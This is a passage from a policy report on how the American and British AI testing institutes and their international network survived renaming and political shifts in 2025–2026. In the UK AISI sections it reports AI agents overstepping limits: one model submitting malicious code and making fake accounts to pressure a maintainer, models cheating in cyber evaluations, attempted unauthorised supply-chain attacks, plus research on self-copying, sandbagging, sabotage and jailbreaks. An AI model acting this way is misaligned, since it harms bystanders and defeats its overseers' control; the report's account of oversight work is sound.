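All four could happen to an AI institution. A code of conduct written for the models of 2023 would drift if nobody revised it as models became more capable. Adding a trade fair to a summit that kept its safety session would be layering. A testing office would undergo conversion if its staff used the same methods to look for different dangers.

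Mahoney and Thelen expect the kind of change to depend on whether an institution's defenders can block changes and how much room there is to interpret its rules. Conversion is most likely where the defenders are weak and the rules are loose. The American institute fits this description closely, because no statute protected it and the president could give it new tasks. Where defenders are strong, their theory points to drift if the rules are loose and layering if they are tight. This fits the G7 and the OECD better, because the United States cannot rewrite a common text without the other governments' agreement.

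Gradual change can greatly alter an institution. When the Labour Party was founded in 1900, it wanted to abolish the House of Lords, the hereditary upper chamber of the British Parliament. As Mahoney and Thelen recount, later governments kept the chamber but reduced its powers, added members appointed for life, and eventually removed most of the hereditary ones. The House of Lords has clearly survived formally, but it is much harder to say whether it is still the same institution.

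### The realist explanation

Realists argue that the institutions that survive are those the strongest states still want. Debre and Dijkstra cite John Mearsheimer's 1994 work for the view that international organisations are vehicles for their members' interests. A powerful state can ignore an inconvenient rule, withhold funding or set up an alternative, and the other members know this. They may keep meeting without that state, but they can't make the institution effective.

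This argument is unusually strong for AI. Other governments can replace American funding for an ordinary organisation, but they can't so easily replace access to American developers' models or the influence of the government that regulates those developers. Realism also explains conversion well, because a strong state has no reason to close a useful office it can redirect.

Debre and Dijkstra found that neither war between members nor the distribution of power among them had a significant effect on whether organisations died. But they measured power with indicators such as military spending, energy use and population, which don't show whether the strongest member still wanted the organisation. The United States lost interest in 2025 without losing power, so their result is barely relevant to the realist explanation of what followed.

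Borzyskowski and Vabulas, in *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, find that some withdrawals can hasten an organisation's death, but that the departure of a region's dominant state can also lead to reform, countries rejoining, or greater resilience. These findings are hard to reconcile with the simplest realist view. However, a regional organisation may manage without its largest member more easily than an AI testing network can manage without access to American models.

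### Officials and the groups that depend on them

A second explanation is that the people inside organisations work to keep them alive. In a 1976 book, Herbert Kaufman described American government agencies as active participants in the politics of their own survival. Susan Strange argued in 1998 that international officials have too much to lose, including generous pensions, to let their organisations die. Such officials can broker compromises among members, find new tasks, or play governments off against each other.

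When the United States announced in 2018 that it would stop funding the UN agency for Palestinian refugees, the agency campaigned for larger pledges from other governments and kept operating. Officials at UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific organisation, led the response when American contributions stopped in 2011. The quality of staff seems to matter as well as their number. Gray found more zombies among organisations based in cities where the US State Department pays its employees extra for hardship. She used this hardship pay as a sign that good staff would be hard to attract.

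People outside an organisation can also help keep it alive. *Institutional change in varieties of capitalism* argues that an institution's persistence depends partly on what it gives the coalition behind it, as well as on its benefits to society. For an AI institute, that coalition could include companies that want a single government contact for testing and researchers who rely on its methods.

Large organisations do sometimes die, but only four with more than 50 staff did so in Debre and Dijkstra's sample. Three of them, including the League of Nations, ended after a world war or an upheaval on a similar scale. The fourth, the Intergovernmental Bureau for Informatics, closed because computing was changing quickly and UNESCO was competing with the bureau. Both problems could easily arise in AI. *The Death of Major International Organizations*, a later study, identifies 21 such exceptions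 since 1815.

This explanation fits an international secretariat better than a national office. UN officials can appeal to more than a hundred other governments, while the American institute's staff work for the administration that changed the institute's purpose. The staff could look for allies in Congress or industry, but they couldn't ask another government to take over their budget.

### Is conversion a form of replacement?

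Some institutions that appear to have survived may in fact have been replaced. If a government gives an office a new mandate, new priorities and a new name, we could say that it closed one institution and opened another in its place. If we called this persistence, we would be counting the theory's failures as successes.

Researchers disagree about such cases even when they agree on the facts. Debre and Dijkstra treat the change from the OEEC to the OECD as a replacement, and so a kind of failure, although the new organisation kept the Paris headquarters and most of the members. Gray treats the two as one organisation that changed. In her account, regular meetings in the late 1950s preserved a forum where members could agree on a new role, even though the organisation produced little at the time.

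A better test is whether the institution's new work relies on its old staff, methods and contacts. If it does, the government did not have to rebuild them, and those assets persisted even if the original purpose is gone. If the government had to hire new specialists and negotiate new access, it kept little more than a legal shell, and "replacement" is the more accurate word. Fidelity to purpose has to be judged separately from money and staff, because an institution can keep one without the other.

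### What each explanation predicts

These explanations can overlap. The United States might redirect an office for realist reasons, with the help of officials who want to keep their jobs, and save money by reusing what was there. Each explanation can still be tested against particular cases, as long as American interests aren't inferred from the results. The documents of 2025 are a better guide to those interests. The administration still wanted cyber and biological testing, but it had turned against the summits' safety agenda and codes of conduct like the G7's.

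The explanations are clearest to tell apart when an institution survived even though it would have been easy to rebuild, or when it kept working on something Washington had rejected.

| | Persistence claim | Realist explanation | Officials and dependent groups | Conversion as replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | May change, with the same members and routines underneath | Follow US preferences wherever the United States has control | Change to whatever wording protects the office | Change along with the mandate |
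| Budgets | Members keep paying for what would be costly to rebuild, and let the rest go | Money follows the aims of the United States or another strong backer | Hold up best where there are many staff or well-organised users | Continue, but pay for different work |
| US attendance | Continues where returning later would be costly, perhaps at a lower level | Continues only where it serves the aims of 2025 | Working-level officials keep coming after ministers stop | Continues or resumes once the purpose has changed |
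| Output | Original work continues in adapted form | Work that Washington rejected shrinks unless another strong state supports it | Staffed bodies find new tasks, and unstaffed ones lapse first | Original work stops, and the same office produces something else |
| What would count against it | Institutions that are costly to rebuild collapse while cheap ones keep working | Rejected work continues without any strong state behind it | Well-staffed offices close while bodies without staff carry on | The original work continues under the new name |

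## What happened to the United States institute?

The American testing institute has survived, although it was the easiest of these institutions to close because it had no basis in statute and President Trump had revoked the order that set its tasks. It began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute (AISI). It was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in the autumn of 2026.

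### From AISI to CAISI

Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, left in February 2025, and the administration did not take the institute to the Paris summit that month. The institute narrowly escaped heavy cuts by DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting team, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership*.

That article, from May 2025, takes its title from a name that officials considered but never used. One of its sources had seen an early draft of the press release, in which the institute kept largely the same responsibilities, including its work with other countries. At that stage, at least some officials planned to keep much the same office under a new name that still included the word "safety".

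The final version went further. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced it on 3 June in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). He complained that people had used national security as a guise for "censorship and regulations", though the institute had no power to regulate. He promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards".

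### What the new mandate kept, dropped and added

Lutnick's statement listed six tasks. The table compares them with the institute's earlier work, as shown by the 2023 order and the institute's record up to January 2025.

| Area | Before the 2025 shift | June 2025 mandate | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreements with developers | Voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic | Voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators | Kept |
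| Dangerous capabilities | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and evasion of human control | "Demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" | Kept, with a shorter list |
| Guidelines and standards | Guidance on safety and security | Guidance on security, and help for industry with voluntary standards | Kept, without the word "safety" |
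| Other federal agencies | A joint taskforce on national security risks | Joint evaluations with defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies | Kept |
| Foreign AI | Not among its main tasks | Assess rivals' models, their adoption, hidden backdoors and foreign influence | Added |
| Work abroad | Chaired the Network and tested models with Britain | Oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other governments and secure US dominance of standards | Redirected |

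The testing programme changed least. The institute stayed inside NIST and remained the main office that AI companies dealt with on testing.

The most important omission from the new list is the evasion of human control. Staff could still study dangers that aren't listed, because the list begins with "such as". But those dangers would have to be "demonstrable", which favours risks that testers can show today over risks that later models might bring.

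The institute's role abroad changed most. Officials who had worked with other governments' institutes on common methods could now attend the same meetings mainly to oppose foreign rules, which is a clear case of conversion.

### More companies and more tests

The institute soon began its new work on foreign models. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and it later evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, from another Chinese company, Moonshot. The second evaluation tested for censorship in several languages. According to NIST, the model agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when staff prompted it in Chinese, but 7% when they used English.

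The institute was also testing many more American models. On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which raised the number of developers working with it from two to five. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. It had tested only two models by the end of 2024, so this was fast growth even for a new office, and it shows that the institute was still doing substantial work.

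According to the same announcement, developers often supplied versions of their models with weaker safeguards or none, so that testers could measure abilities that the safeguards would otherwise hide. Experts from other agencies could take part, and some tests could use classified facilities. The institute had also renegotiated its partnerships from President Biden's term to fit Lutnick's instructions and the 2025 action plan, so it kept its access to the models under new terms.

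Within a week, the Commerce Department had removed the announcement from its website. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) found no explanation. Deleting the announcement didn't by itself cancel any agreement, and the institute's next major report is good evidence that companies were still cooperating. In July, its staff compared a Chinese model with versions of Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that lacked some of the public versions' safeguards, so the developers must have helped.

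On 29 May NIST also renamed the institute's consortium, a group of companies, universities and other organisations that it had set up in 2024 to support the institute's work. The consortium now concentrates on innovation and adoption, but according to NIST's descriptions, all six of its task groups deal with measuring and evaluating AI. The institute also helps evaluate AI systems that the government might buy, under an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies.

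The institute's partnership with Scale AI, a company that builds evaluations, has lasted through both changes of name. The two agreed in February 2025 to develop tests together, an idea that came from their contacts when the institute was new. The government chose chemistry as the first subject. Scale released the resulting benchmark on 28 October 2026, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

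The test, called DualChem, has 600 questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale ran it on about 30 frontier models, which answered about half the questions correctly on average, while the best answered about two-thirds. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might be dangerous. The original safety institute was meant to do this sort of work, and the test relies on a relationship from that period.

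### Who is in charge?

The institute had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the administration appointed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, and the White House pushed him out four days after he started. PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (2026) relays a report that his ties to Anthropic were the reason. The company had clashed with the administration over military use of its models.

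His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July. The Commerce Department gave no reason, although by one account the post was always meant to be temporary. Arvind Raman then became acting head while remaining director of NIST.

Meanwhile, other parts of the government were taking a bigger role in testing. On 2 June Trump signed an order instructing the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to set up a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of advanced models. They would also decide which models were powerful enough to be covered. The NSA's director would decide when to share the results with developers and researchers, according to the Office of Senator Ted Budd's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026).

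Companies could voluntarily give the government access to a model up to 30 days before its wider release. Some officials thought the order gave work that CAISI was already doing to a new group, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

If they were right, the government set up a second process even though it already had an office with the staff, methods and company agreements for this work, which counts against the persistence claim. But it did not drop the institute, which has a part in the administration's framework for testing models before deployment, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

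It is hard to tell how large a part the institute plays. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that officials had finished the framework in August but had not published it. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* adds that officials later withheld key documents from a nonprofit that had sued under the Freedom of Information Act, despite an agreement reached after the lawsuit.

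The White House also gained more direct control over the institute. Around April, Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage it: Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. By October the administration planned to move three of the institute's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the two men. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department, according to the same Reuters story, which was based on reporting by The Information.

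In an Associated Press investigation in November, two former government officials said that the administration had recently asked the institute's officials to report informally to a White House office (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). Critics feared that the White House might soften findings to suit the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the institute more attention and money. Both could be right, since the institute could gain influence while losing independence.

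### Which publications stopped

In early June 2026, officials including Cairncross told the institute to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies put the new order into effect. Internal testing was to continue. Reports on individual models did not stop at once, and the institute kept publishing guidance. By November, the Associated Press was describing it as having stopped publishing its research altogether, which was too broad.

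| Kind of publication | Before June 2026 | From June to early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports on individual American models | Two with Britain in late 2024 | None among NIST's listed AI news |
| Reports on individual Chinese models | DeepSeek, Kimi K2 Thinking and others | GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in July, then none listed |
| Censorship scores for Chinese models | Published for Kimi K2 Thinking | Missing from the GLM-5.2 report |
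| Guidance and testing methods | Reports on statistics and on monitoring models in use | Incident guidance in October, then a draft on measuring uplift |

The two July reports both came out after the directive. One was a preliminary assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K3 that the institute carried out with its British counterpart. The other was NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), released on 17 July. Z.ai, a Chinese company, had released GLM-5.2 with open weights, so anyone can download and run it. Officials may have been more relaxed about reports on Chinese models because they reveal few secrets of American companies.

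The full report, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), shows the kind of detail the public no longer gets to see about newer models. Staff ran GLM-5.2 on their own cloud servers rather than rely on the company's version. In one test, they gave each model a copy of Chrome's JavaScript engine with a known flaw, along with the patch that fixes it, and asked it to build the most powerful attack it could. They awarded points for each step towards taking control of the program. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, against 57.2% for Mythos Preview. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but none of the ten attack-building tasks staff used to test its safeguards.

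Staff also combined many tests into a single scale. A model that leads another by 400 points has ten times the odds of solving a task, so if the lower model has a 50% chance, the higher one has about a 91% chance. On this scale GLM-5.2 roughly matched GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. The comparison is part of the institute's new job of tracking competition with China, but it uses the same kind of testing as the safety work.

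The missing censorship scores are harder to explain. In its 2025 action plan, the administration asked for this kind of testing and for the institute to publish its evaluations "as appropriate". The GLM-5.2 report covers capabilities, cyberattacks, security and safeguards but has no section on censorship. In an August letter to Lutnick, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with the Chinese Communist Party, asked whether the institute would test future Chinese models for propaganda at all. Secrecy or diplomatic caution might explain the omission, but hostility to safety research can't, because the administration had wanted the scores.

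The October guidance came from the institute, the NSA's AI security centre and CISA. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) lists ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test AI agents, which are systems that can act on their own. It covers "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that breach the limits set by its operator. The practices include restricting agents' access to networks, watching for ways a model could copy itself, and building the means to shut an agent down quickly. The last is sharing information about incidents publicly.

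The draft on uplift covers how much an AI system adds to what a person could already do, for example in making a weapon. The institute is taking public comments on it until 22 February 2027. The institute therefore still advises outsiders on how to test models, but it has largely stopped sharing the results of its own tests.

### The third name

On 29 September 2026, Trump signed an executive order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" across the federal government (the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026)). Researchers usually use "superintelligence" to mean AI that far exceeds human abilities, but the order uses it for AI in general. The order covers official communications, websites, reports and policy documents and does not change existing laws, according to Free Press Journal's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). Trump also gave his science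 adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to Stanciuc's *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (2026).

By 12 October the institute was called CAISSI. In late November, its description of itself listed the same six tasks as Lutnick's statement of June 2025, almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI" (NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*). Since the order applied to the whole government, we can learn almost nothing about the institute's purpose from this change of name. Its first renaming in 2025 is much more informative because it came with a new mandate.

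### The attempt to put the institute into law

On 25 June 2026 the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill that would write the institute into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would rename it again, to the Center for AI Security and Innovation, and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, twice the maximum that Congress had provided for 2026.

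Jay Obernolte, the Republican who sponsored the bill, thought even this was too little. He proposed $100 million a year and no cap on how many technical experts the institute could hire, but withdrew both amendments because nobody yet knew how much the institute would need. He expected to have a better figure by the time the bill was ready for the full House. He was also working with a Democrat, Lori Trahan, on a broader draft that would combine the institute's legal status with limits on state AI laws.

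The committee vote is good evidence that the institute had gained supporters who could outlast one administration. Budd, a Republican, defended the institute's work five days after the vote, and OpenAI had called for a stronger institute earlier that month. This fits the explanation that institutions survive partly because outside groups come to depend on them. The vote alone did not protect the institute, however, because the House and Senate must both pass a bill, and authorising money only permits later spending.

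Some of that support may depend on the tasks added in 2025. Budd praised the institute for exposing security flaws in DeepSeek's models, and Khanna wanted more testing of Chinese propaganda. The new tasks may therefore have brought the institute allies who would have been less interested in its original safety mission.

### How the institute scores

| Measure | Result by early December 2026 | Main evidence |
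|---|---|---|
| Formal survival | Strong | It still exists within NIST, although no statute protected it in 2025 |
| Membership | Does not apply to a national office | As a rough substitute, its developer partners rose from two to five |
| Money and staff | Weak | About $10 million a year, as at the start, with departures and no permanent head |
| Output | Mixed | Far more tests and new guidance, but few public findings |
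| Access to AI models | Strong at last sight | Five companies had agreed to testing by May, and staff had special versions of American models in July |
| Fidelity to purpose | Partial | It kept most of its risk testing but gained work on foreign models and against foreign regulation |

The institute has survived formally, and it does too much work to count as a zombie institution. It has not fully survived functionally, because its purpose has changed and its resources have not grown with its workload. Its budget is about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News, even though the United States has many more of the leading developers.

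The access score is the least certain because it rests on evidence from the middle of the year, before the administration finished its secret framework. Companies may since have given the institute even earlier access, or they may have gone to the NSA instead.

### Was it the same institute?

Some observers think officials renamed the institute in 2025 to drop the unpopular word "safety" so that the testing could continue. The early draft supports this view, since it combined a new name with nearly the same duties. So does the institute's record over the following year. People had expected it to turn from safety to speeding up AI, but it kept testing and evaluating models, as Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) noted.

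Others saw the new name as a real change of purpose. Carvao (2025) described a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to innovation, speed and global competition. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, also linked the name to the administration's embrace of AI development. The mandate supports their view on the institute's work abroad and its new attention to China. Carvao's point about accountability looks stronger now than when he made it in July 2025, because the institute was still publishing its model reports then.

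The first view is right about how the institute works. Its tests, company agreements and partnership with Scale all grew out of what existed before 2025, so by the standard in the previous section this is a conversion rather than a replacement. But the second view is right about whom the institute serves, because the administration changed what the institute should argue for abroad and later restricted what the public could learn from its work.

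The October guidance complicates both views, because it deals with AI systems that escape human control, the risk that Lutnick's mandate had left out. By September, after alarming incidents with AI agents, Trump himself was asking companies to police themselves under a voluntary safety pact, so the institute's staff had not simply kept the subject alive against the administration's wishes. Sixteen months after dropping the subject from the mandate, the government had become interested in the institute's original work again, and it still had an office that could help to write the guidance.

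## Did the other institutes and their network hold together?

The American institute survived under a government that had turned against part of its work. Most other governments with AI testing institutes had not turned against theirs, but the United States had led the network linking those institutes, and American companies made many of the models they wanted to test. Their situation is closer to the one Keohane studied.

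### Britain drops "Safety" from the name

Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, renamed the country's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (UK AISI under either name) on 14 February 2025, three days after Vance's speech in Paris. He announced the change at the Munich Security Conference. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the new name reflected a focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute also gained a team to study criminal misuse of AI with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry.

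The government ruled out work on bias and freedom of speech. In a letter ten days later, Kyle (2025) told Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee, that his department was dealing with both subjects through other programmes, including a competition for ways to reduce bias in AI. The exclusion probably changed little at UK AISI. None of the posts on its blog from before the renaming was mainly about either subject, judging by their titles and summaries. By May 2024 the institute was already testing models' cyber, chemical and biological abilities, and how well they could act as agents.

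When the institute was renamed, Kyle said that its work would not change, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start. The earlier tests support both statements.

In his letter, Kyle also told Onwurah that risks might come from AI models themselves as well as from people misusing them, and that Britain could not afford to ignore this. UK AISI therefore dropped "safety" from its name but still covered risks from the models themselves, which the American mandate left out four months after Kyle's letter.

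### Did Washington influence the change?

The evidence for American influence is circumstantial. Kyle acted within days of Vance's speech, and Britain had joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris summit's statement. He also ruled out two subjects, bias and free speech, that could have caused trouble with the Trump administration. His tone was close to Vance's too. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he said that Britain rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists".

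But Britain wasn't copying the American institute, which kept "safety" in its name until June.

The British government also had its own reasons. In January it had published a plan to use AI for economic growth, and Kyle argued in Munich that the growth would not come unless Britain could reduce the risks. An office for "security" fits that argument because it suggests protecting people from criminals and hostile states rather than slowing the technology down. Kyle told Onwurah that the change also matched what the public expected of such an organisation.

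The new US position may well have affected the timing, and perhaps the wording, but there is much less sign that it affected the work. A government trying to please the Trump administration on substance would have had little reason to keep studying whether AI could escape human control.

Some critics thought the real change was towards the military. The AI Now Institute, a research group, published the *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025), which pointed to UK AISI's partnership with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the defence ministry's research arm. The group took this as a sign that Britain was turning to frontier AI for defence. Kyle described the partnership more narrowly, as a way to assess whether advanced models have scientific abilities with both civilian and military uses. Most of what UK AISI has published since then fits his description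 better, because it is about testing models and their safeguards.

### What Britain's institute has done since

UK AISI has far more money than its American counterpart. DSIT, the department for science and technology, planned to give it £66 million in 2025/26 and £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30. That is a 9% cut followed by a freeze, so inflation will reduce the budget's value further. Even so, few of the institutions in this account have a budget planned four years ahead. The institute had more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024, and its leaders reported further growth in 2025.

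By the end of that year it had tested more than 30 advanced models, according to *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025). Adam Beaumont, the institute's director at the time, also described tests of the safeguards that OpenAI and Anthropic use against biological misuse. The tests exposed dozens of weaknesses, including "universal jailbreaks", which get past a model's safeguards on many different requests.

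UK AISI continued its research on loss of control throughout. In 2025 it built a test for early signs that a model could copy itself, and tried ways to detect sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities during a test. In February 2026 it announced the first 60 projects in a £27 million programme that it runs with outside partners. The programme funds work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. In April it published tests of whether models would sabotage safety research, and in July it reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber evaluations.

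The institute also kept studying AI's effects on society, though it had dropped bias and free speech as research topics. One experiment measured how well chatbots could change the opinions of more than 76,000 people, and another study examined whether chatbots misinform voters.

In July 2026, AI agents in a cyber evaluation took actions against real people who had nothing to do with the test. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer to accept the code. According to UK AISI (2026), nobody was harmed. The institute published an incident report, tightened its security and then studied why the model had ignored its limits.

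This was a serious failure for an office whose job is to test dangerous models safely. But it was open afterwards, whereas the American institute had largely stopped publishing test results by then. In September, UK AISI published results showing that another American model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, tried unauthorised attacks on the software supply chain more often in simulations than earlier OpenAI models had.

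By late 2026 the institute also had the prime minister's attention. The government's website lists it as part of the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister, although the institute's own site still places it in DSIT. On 30 November it published its two directors' *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). The same day, The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported the institute's view that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable proof they would work on more powerful systems. Burnham told a parliamentary committee that day that AI could outpace human control, and he wants the G20 to reach a deal on it in 2027.

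### Seventeen days without new American models

UK AISI depends on others for access to models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it has no legal power to demand a model from a developer. Parliament would have to pass a law to give it that power. The lack of it hardly mattered for almost three years, because the leading companies cooperated.

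In early September 2026, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and the life sciences, to American organisations only. It was the first time the company had released a model without submitting it to the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) beforehand, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026). OpenAI was still cooperating, and UK AISI tested its Astra model that same week.

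On 22 September, Anthropic released another model, Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released two more, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with UK AISI until US agencies had completed their review. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) understood the request to cover the models released that week.

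The request came from the office of Cairncross, the national cyber director. The White House wanted to make sure that US systems were secure before partners received the models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). According to Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026), an American official added that these were American companies and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. Such a policy is hard to reconcile with the British test of Astra three weeks earlier, unless US agencies had already finished reviewing it.

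By 11 October the administration had reversed its position, and American developers could again give Britain early access to their models, according to a Telegraph report summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The next day the British government said in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that UK AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, after work with developers and the US government.

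Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. The interruption lasted longer for Mythos 5.1 because Anthropic had withheld that model from the start of the month.

The realist explanation predicted this weakness. Britain had the staff, budget and political will, but a request from Washington, with no published legal order behind it, was enough to cut off its supply of new models.

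The reversal is harder to interpret because the administration gave no public reason for it. The Straits Times interpreted it as a sign of a softer attitude to international safety work. The administration may also have valued the British tests, which had helped American companies find and fix flaws in their models. Either way, UK AISI got its access back because the United States allowed it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri concluded that the institute should rely less on early access and develop other strengths, such as research on verifying claims about AI systems.

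### Where the word "safety" survived

If other governments had followed the 2025 US shift, they would probably have renamed or closed their institutes too. The table covers every member of the Network except the United States and Kenya. Most of the resource figures date from each institute's launch, so they are a better guide to its size than to any change since 2025.

| Member | Institute and remit | Resources | Since the 2025 shift |
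|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | AI Safety Institute, launched in February 2024 to develop evaluation methods and standards | Housed in a government technology agency | Still a member of the Network |
| Canada | Canadian AI Safety Institute, launched in November 2024 to research the risks of advanced AI | C$50 million over five years | Kept its name and wrote a paper for the Network |
| South Korea | AI Safety Institute, launched in November 2024 for evaluation and research | Housed in a state research institute | Still a member, with a Network meeting in Seoul in July 2026 |
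| Singapore | Singapore AI Safety Institute, named in May 2024, for research and testing | Based in a university centre that began with S$50 million | Kept its name and wrote a paper for the Network |
| France | National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA), announced in January 2025 | Pools the work of existing public bodies | Wrote a paper for the Network |
| Australia | No dedicated institute when it joined the Network | A$29.9 million for a new institute | Set up an AI Safety Institute, which made an agreement with UK AISI in May 2026 |
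| European Union | AI Office, set up in 2024, which also oversees general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act | Part of the European Commission, with a planned staff of about 140 | Still a member of the Network |

Australia is the most informative case. Its government announced an institute in November 2025, ten months after the shift began, and put "safety" in the name, though it could easily have chosen another word. This suggests it did not think the word had become a liability in Washington. The Canadian and Singaporean institutes also still had "safety" in their names when they wrote for the Network in July 2026.

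The name of France's institute is weak evidence of an early move towards security, because the French word *sécurité* commonly covers both safety and security. The French government announced the name two weeks before Britain renamed its own institute.

Few other national institutes therefore followed the United States in changing their vocabulary. No government in the table closed its institute, and each can choose its institute's name without consulting the United States.

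But most of these offices are small. Canada's launch budget averages C$10 million a year, roughly a tenth of what Britain spends. Keohane's warning about weak states suggests that without the United States, the Network's work would depend heavily on Britain.

### The Network changes its name and its leader

The ten founding members set out what they wanted when they met in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described its members as technical organisations that wanted to advance AI safety, help governments and the public understand the risks, and suggest ways to reduce harm. They planned to work in four areas:

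- **Research** on the risks and abilities of advanced AI, with members sharing the most relevant results.
- **Testing**, including common practices and possibly joint exercises.
- **Guidance** on matters such as how to interpret test results.
- **Inclusion**, meaning that countries at every level of development would get information and technical tools.

The members made modest commitments. They "plan" and "intend" to do things, often "as appropriate", and none promised money or access to models. Breaking such loose commitments would do little harm to a member's reputation, so the concern for reputation that Keohane relied on gives the Network little protection.

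The United States chaired the Network from the start until early December 2025, when the members met in San Diego alongside NeurIPS, a large AI research conference. They adopted the name International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became "Network Coordinator". The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the changes to the Network's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. It did not explain why the United States gave up the lead.

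The new name would have suited the Trump administration because it avoids "safety" and refers to measurement, NIST's traditional work. The Network's ten members work by agreement and need wording they can all accept, so the American move away from "safety" could affect the Network's name even while most of the national institutes kept theirs. But the British also had reasons to like the new name, since they had dropped "safety" themselves, and Beaumont presented the change as a commitment to rigorous evidence.

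The members published their first shared conclusions under this name in February 2026, a week before the New Delhi summit. They agreed on principles about reproducibility, transparency and the objectives of a test, according to MLex's *Global AI safety institutes share consensus and questions on AI evaluations* (2026). They left other questions open, such as how to test a complete AI system and not just the model inside it, and how much evaluators should reveal.

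In July they met again in Seoul, alongside another research conference, and completed their first guidance document. It is for third-party evaluators, meaning testers who work for neither the developer nor the user of a model. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes four parts:

- how to define what a test is for and choose suitable benchmarks
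- how to keep results comparable, for example by using the same settings and scoring rules
- how to improve prompts and tools until a model shows what it can really do
- how to run tests, keep logs and find errors

Three institutes also published answers to open questions about evaluation. Singapore's institute argued that testers should build realistic environments and judge both a system's results and how it reaches them. Canada's institute said evaluators should be as open as possible about their methods but withhold details that could help someone build a weapon or defeat a safeguard. INESIA advised testers with little time or money to ask first which decision a test will inform, and to start with quick tests that show whether a closer look is worthwhile. Two of these papers addressed questions that the members had left open in February, so the Network was making steady progress on a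 programme of work.

### What the new texts leave out

Much of the founding plan remains. The members still want common testing practices and a shared technical understanding, and the guidance is more concrete than anything they had in 2024.

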